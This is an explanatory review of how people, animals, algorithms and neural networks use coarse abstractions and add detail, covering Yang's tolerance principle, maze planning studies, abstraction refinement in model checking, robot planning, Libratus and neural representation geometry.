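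Part of the shortfall came from how people confuse shapes. When they were wrong, they tended to choose a neighbouring ellipse, whereas the best strategy under the basic formula would spread errors evenly. They also used narrow buttons more often for the thinnest and roundest ellipses, which are easier to identify. Models that included noisy perception predicted people's answers better than the basic formula did, and were among the three best models for nine of the 11 participants.

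The conditions always ran from easy to hard, so practice should have helped people most in the hardest ones. Lack of practice is therefore unlikely to explain the move to wider buttons, though seven hours of testing could have caused some fatigue. The participants also only had to choose among three levels the researchers gave them, whereas people outside the laboratory usually have to work out for themselves which details to ignore.

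### Leaving things out of a plan

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, studied people who had to choose how much detail to use in planning. Their example is someone moving a coffee table across a living room. A plan that includes the table but ignores the couch is simple, but the person may back into the couch while following it. The value of a simplified picture therefore depends on how well the resulting plan works in the real room.

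Their formula subtracts one unit from the plan's utility for each cause and effect that the planner considers. In their experiments, people moved a dot through mazes, and each step also lowered the utility by one unit. An obstacle is therefore worth considering if ignoring it would make the route more than about one step longer.

In the first experiment, 161 people solved 12 mazes, each with seven fixed obstacles in a new layout. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. They reported more awareness of the obstacles that the formula predicted they would consider. Another experiment, with 78 people, tested whether people simply notice whatever lies near their route. It used new mazes in which some important obstacles were far from the best path, and the formula still predicted which obstacles people remembered.

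In another version, the obstacles stayed hidden until people moved the mouse pointer over them, and the formula predicted which ones people looked at and for how long. Ho and colleagues also ran control groups that saw the same mazes without planning a route, or followed someone else's trail. The formula explained part of the planners' memory that the control groups' results did not.

The experiments support the idea that people leave out details selectively, but not that they calculate the best selection. With seven obstacles there are 2⁷ = 128 possible selections, and the researchers' program works out and tests a plan for every one. Planning once with all seven obstacles would be much less work. Ho and colleagues say their program is not meant to describe how people arrive at a simplification, and leave that question to future research.

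### When one agent has several tasks

A limit on information also affects how many different tasks an agent can do well. In *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence*, Turner, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) simulated an agent that starts in the middle of a three-by-three grid and has to reach a reward in one of two possible places. The agent can keep only a limited number of bits about its situation, including which reward to pursue.

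If the two places are on opposite edges, the agent needs about one bit of information to choose between up and down. With less, it can't reliably reach both. Turner and colleagues found that the agent then specialised in one reward if that reward was closer or appeared more often. If both were equally easy to reach and equally common, it moved towards each with probability one half, which they call a coverall strategy.

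Part of this hedging comes from the measure of distortion, which compares the agent's choices with the best ones. The measure becomes infinite if the agent never takes an action that the best policy requires, so the agent can't ignore either reward completely. Suppose one reward appears 70 percent of the time and only the first move counts. An agent with no information would be right most often if it always went towards the common reward, which would succeed in 70 percent of cases. To minimise this distortion, it would instead go there 70 percent of the time and be right in only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent of cases.

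A lack of information can hurt performance more on a simpler task than on a more complicated one. Going to adjacent corners takes more bits than going to opposite edges, because the agent has to make turns. But the routes to adjacent corners share a direction, so an agent with very few bits can still make some progress towards both. The routes to opposite edges have nothing in common, and Turner and colleagues found that agents with very little information performed worse on opposite edges than on adjacent corners. How well a coarse description transfers between tasks therefore depends on how much their solutions overlap.

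Turner and colleagues also prove that the agent loses at most √D / (√2 × (1 − γ)²) compared with the best policy, where D is the smallest distortion it can achieve with its bits and γ is the discount factor. Like the bound for approximate merging, this bound is often too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, the largest possible loss is 10, and the bound is lower than that only when D is less than 0.02.

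### How many exceptions a rule can have

The linguist Charles Yang approached a similar problem by counting search steps instead of bits. A child learning English has to decide whether "add -ed" is a general rule for the past tense or applies only to certain verbs. In *A User's Guide to the Tolerance Principle* (2018), Yang proposes that a learner adopts a rule for N items if the number of exceptions is at most N/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm.

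| Items the rule could cover | Exceptions allowed | Share of items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 40% |
| 100 | 22 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 145 | 14.5% |
| 5,000 | 587 | 11.7% |

The derivation assumes that the mind searches a list of words one at a time, starting with the most frequent. By Zipf's law, a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the second word is half as common as the first. In a list of N words, the word at rank i takes i steps to reach and has probability 1/(i × H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N. Each word adds i × 1/(i × H) = 1/H steps to the average search, so the average search takes N/H steps.

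A speaker with a rule first searches the list of exceptions, since "go" must not become "goed". If there are e exceptions, a regular verb has to wait for all e steps before the rule applies. Ma, Chodorow and Valian (2022), in *Intolerant Data*, set out the full comparison. The rule saves time if

(e/N) × (e/Hₑ) + (1 − e/N) × e ≤ N/H

where Hₑ is the same kind of sum as H, but taken up to e. For 100 words, a list without a rule takes 19.3 steps on average. A rule with 10 exceptions takes 9.3 steps, one with 22 takes 18.5, and one with 24 takes 19.8. Yang gets the simpler formula by replacing the sums with natural logarithms.

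A rule for a small class can tolerate a larger share of exceptions, so learners who find no general rule may still find several narrower ones. Yang's *How to wake up irregular (and speechless)* gives the example of German plurals, which have five endings. None covers enough nouns to be a rule for the whole language, but when learners divide the nouns by gender and sound, rules for the smaller groups do cover enough of them.

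A rule can also stop being useful as a learner's vocabulary grows. English speakers say "give me the book" but not "say me the answer". Among the 40 most common verbs of this kind, Yang counts 10 that don't allow the pattern, which is below the limit of 11. Among the top 50, 16 don't allow it, which is above the limit of 13. This could explain why young children say things like "I said them no" and later stop.

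In the most direct test that Yang describes, young children learned nine invented nouns. When five nouns had the same plural ending and four were irregular, almost all the children used the ending for new nouns. When only three had the same ending, none did. Both results fit the limit of about four exceptions for nine items.

Evidence from recorded speech is weaker. Ma and colleagues counted the verbs that eight children had used before they first made an error such as "holded", which shows that a child has learned the rule. Seven of the eight had used more irregular verbs than the principle allows. Adam, for example, had used 306 verbs, of which 62 were irregular, and the limit was about 53. Yang had found a similar excess and suggests that the recordings missed some of Adam's less common regular verbs. Ma and colleagues also caution that recordings capture only part of a child's vocabulary,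 and that the children may have learned the rule before the first recorded error. But if they did learn it earlier, the excess could be larger, because a larger share of the most common verbs is irregular. According to Yang, 76 of the top 200 are irregular, and the limit for 200 is about 37.

The formula also doesn't account for which words are the exceptions. Ma and colleagues give an example with ten words, seven of them irregular, in which whether a rule saves time depends on how the regular and irregular words rank by frequency. Their calculation weights the irregular words by both their frequency and their share of the list. Weighting each word only by its frequency still supports their objection but reverses the direction of the effect. With that weighting, a list without a rule takes 3.4 steps on average. A rule lowers the average to 3.2 steps if the three regular words are the rarest,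 but raises it to 3.8 if they rank second, fifth and sixth, because the search then goes through rare exceptions before it reaches common regular words. If all the regular words are rarer than all the irregular ones, a rule saves some time however many exceptions there are.

This makes the children's behaviour harder to explain. In one version of the experiment with nine nouns, the five regular nouns were also the most common, so a list without a rule would have been faster. The children adopted the rule anyway. Yang also cites other researchers' experiment in which all the words were equally common. The search model would then favour a rule with any number of exceptions, but the children still behaved as N/ln N predicts. Yang admits he doesn't know why the principle works so well when its assumptions are false. The limit may describe what children do well even if saving search time is not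 the reason.

The principle is also weak as a general guide to using abstractions because it ignores the harm done by mistakes. Under the principle, the rule "bridges are safe to cross" would be acceptable if 22 bridges in 100 were flooded, as long as the hiker had memorised those 22. At a new bridge, the hiker would have only the rule. If crossing a flooded bridge loses the hiker 20 hours and waiting at a dry one loses one hour, as in the earlier example, crossing is worthwhile only if fewer than one bridge in 21 is flooded.

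### What a price per bit leaves out

Mutual information measures how much a decision depends on the situation, which can be very different from how much work the decision takes. The answer to whether a 300-digit number is prime contains at most one bit, but finding it takes far more work than reading the number's last digit, which can contain about 3.3 bits. Similarly, "furniture" takes fewer bits than "chair", but the students in the experiment by Rosch and colleagues took longer to match a picture with the broader name.

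Genewein and colleagues connect bits with effort for one kind of agent, which draws actions at random from its default behaviour until one passes a test. If the change from the default takes k bits, the agent needs at least 2ᵏ draws on average. In the animal game, if the agent starts with equal probabilities for all the names at one level, it needs an average of at least 12 draws to find an exact name and at least three to find a super-category. A higher level therefore saves this agent computation, but the effort grows exponentially with the number of bits, while the formula gives every bit the same weight.

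Finding the best level also takes work that isn't included in the formula. Each round of the algorithm for the animal game uses 252 payoffs, one for each combination of 12 animals and 21 possible answers. After a hundred rounds, or about 25,000 calculations, 9 percent of the answers are still at the wrong level. A player could find the best answer for every animal by looking through the 252 payoffs once. The extra work makes sense only if the agent can reuse the result many times, or if a designer does the calculation in advance for an agent with less computing power.

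The animal game also leaves out the main danger of abstract concepts, because the player never has to infer anything from the class. Calling a Rottweiler a mammal is less precise than naming its breed, but still true.

A small change to the game adds that risk. Suppose the player must decide whether to pick the animal up. Picking up the poison dart frog costs $50, and picking up any of the other 11 animals earns $1. A player who can't tell the animals apart should leave them all alone, since picking them up loses $3.25 on average. Telling the frog from the other animals takes 0.41 bits and raises the average pay from nothing to $0.92. Under the formula, this information is worth getting even if a bit costs $2, so the formula can account for a harmful exception that the player knows about.

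But the player has to know the payoff for every animal before applying the formula. Someone who has met only harmless frogs may assume the payoff for the poison dart frog is $1 too. Picking up every animal then looks like the best policy and requires no information, so the player has no reason to gather the 0.41 bits that would prevent the mistake.

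## Detecting a misfit and returning to detail

Someone who has met only harmless frogs can't work out in advance that one kind is dangerous. But they can start with a coarse description and add detail where the description turns out not to fit. This requires a test that detects the misfit and access to the details the description left out. Engineers have built both into programs that check computer hardware, plan routes for robots and play poker.

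### Checking a program with a coarse model

Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues applied this idea to model checking in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000). A model checker examines the states a program or circuit can reach to determine whether a claim about it holds in every run. Each added variable multiplies the number of states, so large designs have too many to examine. The method starts by grouping the states into a few large classes and splits a class only after it causes a false alarm.

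Suppose a program controls a tank that holds a whole number of litres from 0 to 11 and spills at 9 or more. The tank starts empty, and the program follows three rules at each step:

- If the level is exactly 6, drain the tank to 0.
- If the level is exactly 8, open an emergency valve, which also drains it to 0.
- At any other level below 9, fill the tank to the next mark, which is at 3, 6 or 9 litres.

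The level therefore goes from 0 to 3 to 6 and back to 0, and the tank never spills. To prove this with less detail, a checker could group the levels into low (0 to 2), middle (3 to 5), high (6 to 8) and spilling (9 to 11). In the coarse model, one class leads to another if at least one level in the first leads to at least one level in the second. The checker then proceeds as follows:

1. **Check the coarse model.** Low leads to middle, and middle leads to high. High leads back to low, because the tank drains at 6 and 8, but also to spilling, because the program fills the tank from 7 to 9. The checker has found an apparent error: low, middle, high, spilling.
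2. **Test the error on the real program.** The checker starts at 0 and follows the same path, keeping only the levels that the program can actually reach. These are 0, then 3, then 6. From 6 the tank drains to 0, so no real run follows the path to the end, and the alarm is false.
3. **Find the class that caused it.** The path breaks off in the high class. The program reaches 6, which doesn't lead to spilling, while 7 leads to spilling but the program never reaches it.
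4. **Split that class.** The checker separates 6 from 7. Level 8 can go with either, because the program doesn't reach it and it doesn't lead to spilling. Clarke and colleagues' method would put it with 7.
5. **Check again.** Middle now leads only to the class containing 6, which leads only to low. No path reaches spilling, so the checker has proved the claim with five classes instead of twelve levels.

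If the tank could start with 7 litres left over from the day before, the second step would find a real run from 7 to 9, and the checker would report it as an error.

Splitting a class removes one false alarm, but the next check may produce another. The process has to end, because the number of states is finite and a class with one state can't be split. In the worst case, the checker ends up checking the full program after doing all the earlier checks. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the split with the fewest new classes is NP-hard, so they use a faster method that may create more classes than necessary.

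A good choice of starting classes prevents many false alarms. Clarke and colleagues' program reads the conditions in the text of the program it is checking, and groups two states only if every condition has the same result for both. In the tank example, the condition "exactly 6" would have given that level its own class from the start. But two states can satisfy the same conditions now and different ones a step later. In one of their examples, the program's variables are x, y and a reset switch. The (x, y) pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) share a class. If the switch is off, the next pairs are (0, 1) and (0, 2), which belong to different classes because one condition tests whether y is 2.

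Clarke and colleagues tested the method on a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 registers. Two other model checkers couldn't handle the design. The new one simplified 144 variables, refined its model three times and found a previously unknown bug. However, Fujitsu's engineers had already cut the design from about 61,500 lines of code to 10,600 by hand. On five smaller designs, the gain depended on size. The new method checked the largest in 546 seconds, compared with 2,343 for a standard method, while two of the others took less than a second with either method.

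### Why there are false alarms but no missed errors

The coarse model of the tank includes every real run, because it links two classes whenever any of their members are linked. If a real run ended in a spill, the matching path through the classes would end in "spilling", and the checker would find it. But the coarse model also contains paths that no real run follows. For example, a path can enter the high class at 6 and leave it from 7, as if the two levels were the same.

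Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues call such a model an over-approximation in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*, the longer 2003 version of their paper. Their example is a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. Merging green and yellow into a single state, "go", lets the model stay in "go" forever, because the step from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to itself. The checker then raises a false alarm that the light may never return to red.

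The guarantee against missed errors holds under two conditions. First, a class can't mix states that the claim distinguishes. If 8 and 9 litres shared a class, the coarse model couldn't represent whether the tank was spilling. Second, the claim has to be about every run. A claim that at least one run does something, such as "the tank can reach 9 litres", might be true in the coarse model only because of a path the real program can't follow.

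An under-approximation leaves out some real behaviour and adds none, so every error it reveals is real, but it may miss others. It is better suited to finding bugs than to proving that there are none.

### Discarding robot plans without losing the best one

A model checker needs to know whether any path leads to an error, whereas a robot usually needs the best path, such as the shortest. Vega-Brown and Roy (2018), in *Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning*, describe how a robot can plan with abstract actions and still find the best detailed path. Each abstract action, such as "go through the hall to the kitchen", stands for all the detailed paths that do this. It also has a lower and an upper bound on the quantity the robot is minimizing, such as distance. For example, the straight-line distance between two doorways is a lower bound on the walk between them. In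 a room without obstacles, the distance between the two points in the doorways that are farthest apart is an upper bound.

Suppose a robot has three routes to its goal. The northern route is between 40 and 55 metres long, the middle one between 50 and 70, and the southern one between 60 and 90. The planner can discard the southern route without working it out in detail, because it is at least 60 metres long and the northern route is at most 55. It then works out the northern route in detail and finds that it is 52 metres long. The middle route could still be as short as 50, so the planner has to examine it more closely. If that raises the middle route's lower bound to 58, the planner has proved that the northern route is the shortest.

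Vega-Brown and Roy call an abstraction admissible if it meets two conditions:

- Every detailed plan covered by an abstract action is also covered by at least one of its refinements, so refining an action never loses a plan.
- The true cost always lies between the bounds.

With an admissible abstraction, the planner finds the best sequence of its detailed actions. If a plan has a finite upper bound, a detailed version of it exists. The downward refinement property would guarantee this for the whole hierarchy. If an obstacle might block a room completely, the planner can't set a finite upper bound until it has examined the room in more detail.

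A planner can still waste a lot of time if its bounds are correct but loose. Vega-Brown and Roy compared four planners on one navigation problem with 10,000 randomly sampled positions.

| Planner | Cost of route | Seconds | Plans examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A*, a standard search without abstraction | 33.4 | 42.1 | 11,807 |
| Earlier planner with abstraction | 33.4 | 160.3 | 25,770 |
| Modified planner | 33.4 | 4.2 | 706 |
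| Modified planner, accepting up to 2.5 times the lowest cost | 35.6 | 0.7 | 48 |

The earlier planner took almost four times as long as the search without abstraction. Where regions touch, the lower bound for moving between them can be zero, so the planner kept evaluating plans that went back and forth because the extra moves appeared to add nothing to the route. The modified planner sets such plans aside instead of deleting them, because the best route sometimes leaves a region and returns. It was then ten times as fast as A*. When Vega-Brown and Roy let it return a worse route, it found one that was only 6 percent worse, although the guarantee allowed up to 150 percent.

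### Adding detail during a poker hand

Adding detail safely is harder against an opponent who can exploit mistakes. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm dealt with this problem in Libratus, their program for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em (*Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, 2018). The game has about 10^161 decision points, so the program first calculated a coarse strategy for the whole game, called the blueprint. The blueprint allowed only some bet sizes and grouped similar hands late in the game. In the last of the four betting rounds, it sorted 2.4 billion possible card combinations into 1.25 million classes.

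When a hand reached the third round, Libratus stopped following the blueprint and calculated a new strategy for the rest of that hand, without grouping the cards. If the opponent then made a bet that the new strategy didn't cover, Libratus included that bet and calculated again. Between sessions, it also extended the early part of the blueprint to cover bet sizes that opponents had used but the blueprint had left out.

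In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals over 20 days. It won about $1.77 million in chips, or 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. (The big blind is the larger of the two bets that players must make before the cards are dealt.) The match tested the whole program, so the result doesn't show how much the finer calculations contributed.

A chess player can analyse the position on the board without asking how it arose, but a poker player's right response depends on what the opponent would have done earlier with other cards. Brown and Sandholm explain this with a coin game. The first player sees how a coin lands and can either sell it or play on. Selling earns 50 cents for heads and loses 50 cents for tails. If the first player plays on, the second player has to guess how the coin landed without seeing it. The first player wins a dollar if the guess is wrong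 and loses a dollar if it is right.

The second player should guess heads a quarter of the time. The first player then gains 50 cents on heads and loses 50 cents on tails, whether they sell or play on, so the average result is zero. But suppose a program recalculates only the guessing stage and assumes that the first player plays on equally often with heads and tails. Under that assumption, every way of guessing gives the same average result, so the program might guess heads every time. A first player who noticed this could sell the coin when it landed heads, play on when it landed tails, and gain 75 cents on average.

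The safeguard is to look for a new strategy that makes none of the opponent's possible hands more profitable than it was against the blueprint. In the calculation, the opponent can either play on with each hand or take what that hand would have earned against the blueprint. If the blueprint guesses heads a quarter of the time, the new strategy must too, because guessing heads less often would help a first player with heads, and guessing it more often would help one with tails.

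If the blueprint's values are exact, the new strategy is no more exploitable than the old one. Without such a limit, a finer strategy could be worse, as in some of the poker abstractions that Waugh and colleagues tested. Libratus had to estimate the blueprint's values, so estimation errors weaken the guarantee. The safeguard also doesn't ensure that the new strategy is much better or that the blueprint was good.

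### Looking beyond the details of a failing solution

More detail doesn't help when the general approach is wrong. An engineer might keep adjusting the size and material of a wheel when the machine needs a belt. To consider the belt, the engineer has to move from "wheel" to a more general concept, "something that turns the product over", which covers both parts.

Müller and Pohl (2023), in *Information acquisition in Adapt/Exchange decisions*, studied when people consider such a change. They asked 25 people to design a part that turns over chocolate bars in a wrapping machine. In each of 30 trials, participants could adapt the existing part or exchange it for one that worked on a different principle. To check either part, they had to choose between two versions of each of four properties, such as size and material, and compare the results with limits on cost, output and other requirements.

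The existing part could meet every limit, miss one limit on a single property, or miss a limit on the total, which made it unacceptable. The table shows how people responded when there was enough time to build the alternative.

| Existing part | Checked the alternative | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Met every limit | 37% | 26% |
| Missed one limit for a single property | 58% | 44% |
| Missed a limit on the total | 88% | 72% |

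People therefore looked for a different principle mainly when the existing one was failing. The tendency was stronger among the 14 participants who usually checked the existing part first. When that part met every limit, they checked the alternative in only 12 percent of trials, about as often as when there wasn't enough time to build the alternative. Skipping the check could be sensible, since checking takes effort and the existing part was good enough.

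Choosing a part that missed a limit on the total was an error, however, and people made it in 28 percent of those trials. They could see the total limits throughout, but learned whether the part had met them only after working through all four properties. The final screen also showed an overall score, and a failing part could still score higher than the alternative. When it did, people exchanged it in 57 percent of trials, compared with 87 percent when the alternative scored higher. Some participants may have relied on the score and overlooked the limit the part had missed.

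How easily people can compare the two principles also matters. In *Adapt/Exchange decisions depend on structural and surface features* (Müller, 2024), participants ran a simulated chemical plant. They could adapt the process by changing the temperature and mixing speed, which put the product at risk, or exchange the reactor for a larger one that required smaller changes. To simulate the work of exchanging it, they had to restack five plastic blocks. The larger the changes needed to keep the old reactor, the more often people exchanged it. In the first of two experiments, with 25 people each, they did so in 17 percent of trials when adapting took 3 steps, 34 percent when it took 6, and 73 percent when it took 18.

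Müller presented the same choices as graphs or as numbers. The format mattered most when adapting took 6 steps. With a single number for each option, people exchanged the reactor in 26 percent of trials if the new one needed half as many steps as the old one, and in 68 percent if it needed a sixth as many. With graphs, they exchanged it in 14 and 26 percent of trials, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The graphs contained all the information in the numbers, but people had to find it and add it up. A second experiment, which put graphs and numbers on the same scale, gave a similar but smaller difference. Both experiments had few participants, so neither shows that people using graphs ignored the comparison altogether.

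Changing principles was probably easier in both studies than it is at work, because the participants always had an alternative in front of them, while engineers often have to think of one themselves. But a professional who expects customers to use a machine for decades has more reason to check every option than a student in a laboratory does.

### When the test or the detail is missing

Without a suitable test, an agent can keep using a poor description indefinitely. The people in Luchins's experiments got the right answers with the long formula, so checking their answers didn't reveal that a shorter method existed. When the formula failed on a later problem, they could clearly tell that it didn't fit, provided they checked the result.

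A test can also miss a problem because the description it relies on is incomplete. The model checker tests its alarms against the tank's program, not a real tank. If rain adds a litre when the level is 6, the program will fill the tank from 7 to 9 and it will spill. But neither the coarse model nor the program includes rain, so the checker raises no alarm. Similarly, if the robot's map leaves out a shortcut that makes the southern route 45 metres long, the lower bound of 60 for that route is wrong. The planner will discard the best route and never examine it again.

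An agent that has a test but no access to the details can tell that something is wrong but can't correct it. If the checker had stored only the four classes of water level and the links between them, it would find the path to spilling but couldn't test it. It would then have to reject a safe program or ignore an alarm that might be real. Similarly, a hiker who remembers only that "the bridge" was safe nine times out of ten knows that it is sometimes dangerous, but can't work out from memory that flooding caused the danger.

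To find out, the hiker would have to go back and observe the bridge in different conditions. The model checker, the robot planner and Libratus don't need new observations, because each has a full description to return to: the text of a program, a map or the rules of poker.

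## General and specific information in neural representations

Unless it observes the world again, a brain or a trained neural network can use only the details that its activity still contains, whereas a model checker can go back to the program text. Neural activity can contain general and specific information at once. How easily the rest of the system can use either kind depends on how the patterns of activity are arranged. Researchers describe this arrangement by treating each pattern as a point in a space with one dimension for every neuron or artificial unit.

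### Four points on a square

Suppose a network sees circles and squares that are red or blue, and its four patterns of activity lie at the corners of a flat square with sides of length 2. Circles are on the left and squares on the right, with red shapes at one edge and blue shapes at the other. A linear readout multiplies the activity of each unit by a weight, adds the results and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. On a flat surface, this is equivalent to drawing a straight line and checking which side a point is on.

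Training a readout to distinguish the red circle from the red square puts a line halfway between them. The same line separates the blue circle from the blue square, so the readout works on blue shapes without being trained on them.

There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label the four points "yes" or "no", and a straight line can produce 14 of them. Of these 14, two give every point the same label, four depend only on shape or only on colour, and eight single out one corner. The remaining two labellings are exclusive-or ("yes" for red squares and blue circles) and its opposite. In both, the "yes" points lie at the ends of one diagonal and the "no" points at the ends of the other. The diagonals cross at their midpoints, so any weighted sum has the same average for both groups, and no threshold can separate them.

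Moving the points off the flat surface solves this problem. If the red square and the blue circle rise by a height h and the other two points sink by h, a plane can separate the points in all 16 ways. But a readout trained on the red shapes then also relies on the square being higher than the circle, and for the blue shapes the square is lower. The direction from circle to square therefore differs between the two colours. The cosine of the angle between these directions is (1 − h²)/(1 + h²), so they are parallel when h is 0 and at right angles when h is 1.

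*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) gives a formula relating this cosine to the errors a readout makes on the new colour. The table applies the formula to the example, assuming that each coordinate varies randomly between trials with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Height h | Cosine | Correct on shape, trained on red and tested on blue | Correct on exclusive-or, using height alone |
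|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 98% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 97% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 91% | 84% |
| 0.75 | 0.28 | 76% | 93% |
| 1 | 0.00 | 50% | 98% |

The information about shape is still present at every height. A readout that didn't use height would identify the shape 98 percent of the time in every row. But a readout trained only on red shapes will tend to use height, because height helps distinguish one red shape from another.

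The amount of noise affects how sharply the two abilities conflict. With a noise standard deviation of 0.25, a height of 0.5 gives more than 99 percent correct on shape and 98 percent on exclusive-or.

### Measuring both abilities in monkeys

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, defined a measure for each ability. Cross-condition generalisation performance measures transfer. To calculate it, they train a linear readout to decode a feature in some conditions, such as red shapes, and test it in others, such as blue shapes, then average the results over all the ways of choosing the training conditions.

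Shattering dimensionality, which is related to flexibility, is the average accuracy of linear readouts over all the ways of splitting the conditions into two equal groups. The four shapes can be split equally in three ways: by shape, by colour and by exclusive-or. If linear readouts of the flat square are always right about shape and colour but at chance on exclusive-or, the score is (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.83. Four points placed at random in a high-dimensional space would score close to 1, but a readout trained on two of them would be at chance on the other two.

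Bernardi and colleagues applied both measures to two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct response to every image changed without warning, and so did the rewards for two of them. Four images in two such contexts make eight conditions, which can be divided into two equal groups in 35 ways. After a change, the monkeys usually got the first image wrong but then did better than chance on images they had not yet seen in the new context. They had apparently learned which responses belonged together, although the screen did not show the context.

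Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two parts of the prefrontal cortex. Just before the neurons could respond to a new image, readouts for the context and for the previous trial's reward generalised across conditions in all three areas. Shattering dimensionality was between 0.70 and 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers compared this with eight points at the corners of a box, the three-feature equivalent of the flat square. When they adjusted the box to generalise as well as the neurons, its shattering dimensionality was always lower than theirs. The neurons therefore preserved distinctions that a perfectly regular arrangement would lose.

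After the image appeared, shattering dimensionality rose to about 0.88 in all three areas. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a readout trained on every condition could still identify the context about 90 percent of the time, but one trained on only some conditions was at chance on the rest. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that combining the image with the context to choose a response may have caused this. But in the hippocampus, a readout of the context still generalised even though shattering dimensionality was just as high, so more detail doesn't always make general information harder to transfer.

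On trials where the monkeys made mistakes, cross-condition generalisation for the context was 7 to 11 percentage points lower. The accuracy of readouts trained on every condition fell by 5 to 7 points, which was not statistically significant. But the estimates for these readouts were much less precise, so the comparison doesn't show that generalisation matters more for behaviour than ordinary accuracy. The test conditions were also new only to the readout, since the monkeys had practised all eight conditions many times.

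Both measures were even higher in an artificial network that Bernardi and colleagues trained to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was greater than 4. In the network's last hidden layer, only these two features generalised across digits better than chance, yet readouts could learn almost any equal split of the digits (shattering dimensionality was 0.96). Training had made the two features easy to transfer without removing the information that distinguished one digit from another.

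### How learning changes the arrangement

The balance between general and specific information can change as an animal learns. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recorded 376 neurons while two macaques learned an exclusive-or rule from scratch. The monkeys saw a colour and then a shape. Blue squares and green diamonds led to a reward, while blue diamonds and green squares did not.

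Early in training, readouts could recover the colour, the shape, the combination of the two that predicted the reward, and even the width of the shape, which never mattered. Over about five weeks, the colour, shape and width became harder to read out, but the combination did not, and shattering dimensionality fell. The combination is an exclusive-or, the one distinction that the flat square can't support, yet it became the main distinction that the neurons made. Learning can therefore create a general feature that suits the task, and that feature need not be a simple property of the stimulus.

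The monkeys then learned two new colours that followed the same rule as the old pair. They began to anticipate unrewarded trials sooner than with the first pair. As the monkeys' training continued, readouts of the context fitted to one pair of colours became more accurate on the other pair, while their accuracy on the original pair stayed about the same. The neurons' information about the context became easier to transfer between pairs, although the amount of information did not increase.

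Losing information about width would matter if width later began to predict the reward, just as colour came to matter to the delivery robot. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that their method encouraged this loss, because width was irrelevant throughout. Animals that switch between tasks, like those Bernardi and colleagues studied, may have more reason to keep details they don't currently need.

Yang and colleagues worked out mathematically how training changes the cosine in a simple linear network. Let ν be the squared strength of the exclusive-or difference relative to the shape difference, which is h² in the example. If its value is νₓ in the network's inputs and νᵧ in the outputs it has to produce, the cosine ends at

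(1 − √(νₓνᵧ)) / (1 + √(νₓνᵧ))

If both values are 0.25, the cosine ends at 0.6. If the network only has to output shape and colour, νᵧ is zero and the cosine ends at 1, however strong the exclusive-or difference is in the inputs. This fits the result with digits, where the required outputs were the features that generalised.

The exact formula assumes symmetrical data and output weights that are always optimal for the current representation. It is harder to predict which solution training selects in realistic networks. In a deeper network that Yang and colleagues trained on pictures, the cosine both rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1. They also found that the nonlinear step in each unit weakens the alignment. Removing that step made readouts transfer better in DINOv3, a vision model, and Gemma 4, a language model. This matters for researchers who use linear readouts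 to detect concepts inside AI systems, because a readout can be accurate on its training examples and still fail in a new context.

A readout can be wrong more often than random guessing. In the square, this happens when h is greater than 1, because the cosine is then negative. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* reports a similar reversal in people who chased prey on a screen. A readout trained on whether the person was on the left or right classified the side of the chosen prey correctly 73 percent of the time, but the side of the unchosen prey only 32 percent of the time. The neurons contained information about both prey's positions, but the left–right code was reversed for the unchosen prey.

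In *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation*, high-frequency stimulation of the brain increased the dimensionality of cortical activity and reduced cross-condition generalisation. But higher dimensionality is not always harmful. *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) studied networks that had to recognise abstract rules in pictures. In its theory, each rule corresponds to a cloud of points, and a cloud with more dimensions should make generalisation easier, possibly because variation spread over many directions has less effect on any single readout. In the networks, the strength of the signal separating the rules mattered more than dimensionality.

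A brain can also hold general and specific information in different places. In *Complementary task representations in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Samborska, Butler and colleagues trained mice on a series of problems with the same structure but different physical layouts. The mice improved from one problem to the next. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex represented the problems in similar ways, while those in the hippocampus were more sensitive to the details of each one.

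### Sharing representations between tasks

Using one representation for several tasks reduces how much a system has to learn, but can prevent it from doing the tasks at the same time. Suppose a network learns four tasks with coloured words: say the colour, say the word, press a key for the colour, and press a key for the word. It could learn one representation of colour and one of words, and connect each to both speech and the keys. Practice at saying colours would then also help it press the right keys for them. But if it tried to say the colour while pressing a key for the word, both representations would be active and each would affect both responses.

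With a separate representation for each task, the network could do both tasks at once, but it would have to learn to recognise colours twice and words twice.

In 2017, Sebastian Musslick, Jonathan Cohen and colleagues showed this conflict in simulations and mathematical analysis. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) notes that their early work used shallow networks and simple tasks, and examines the conflict in deep networks. *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020) asks why a brain would share representations at all if sharing limits multitasking. One reason is that networks tend to learn shared representations when their tasks have a common structure.

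The better choice also depends on how long the agent will use what it learns. Suppose separate representations take 1,000 extra practice trials to learn, and the agent saves the time of one trial each time it does two tasks together. The extra practice saves time overall only if the agent does the two tasks together more than 1,000 times.

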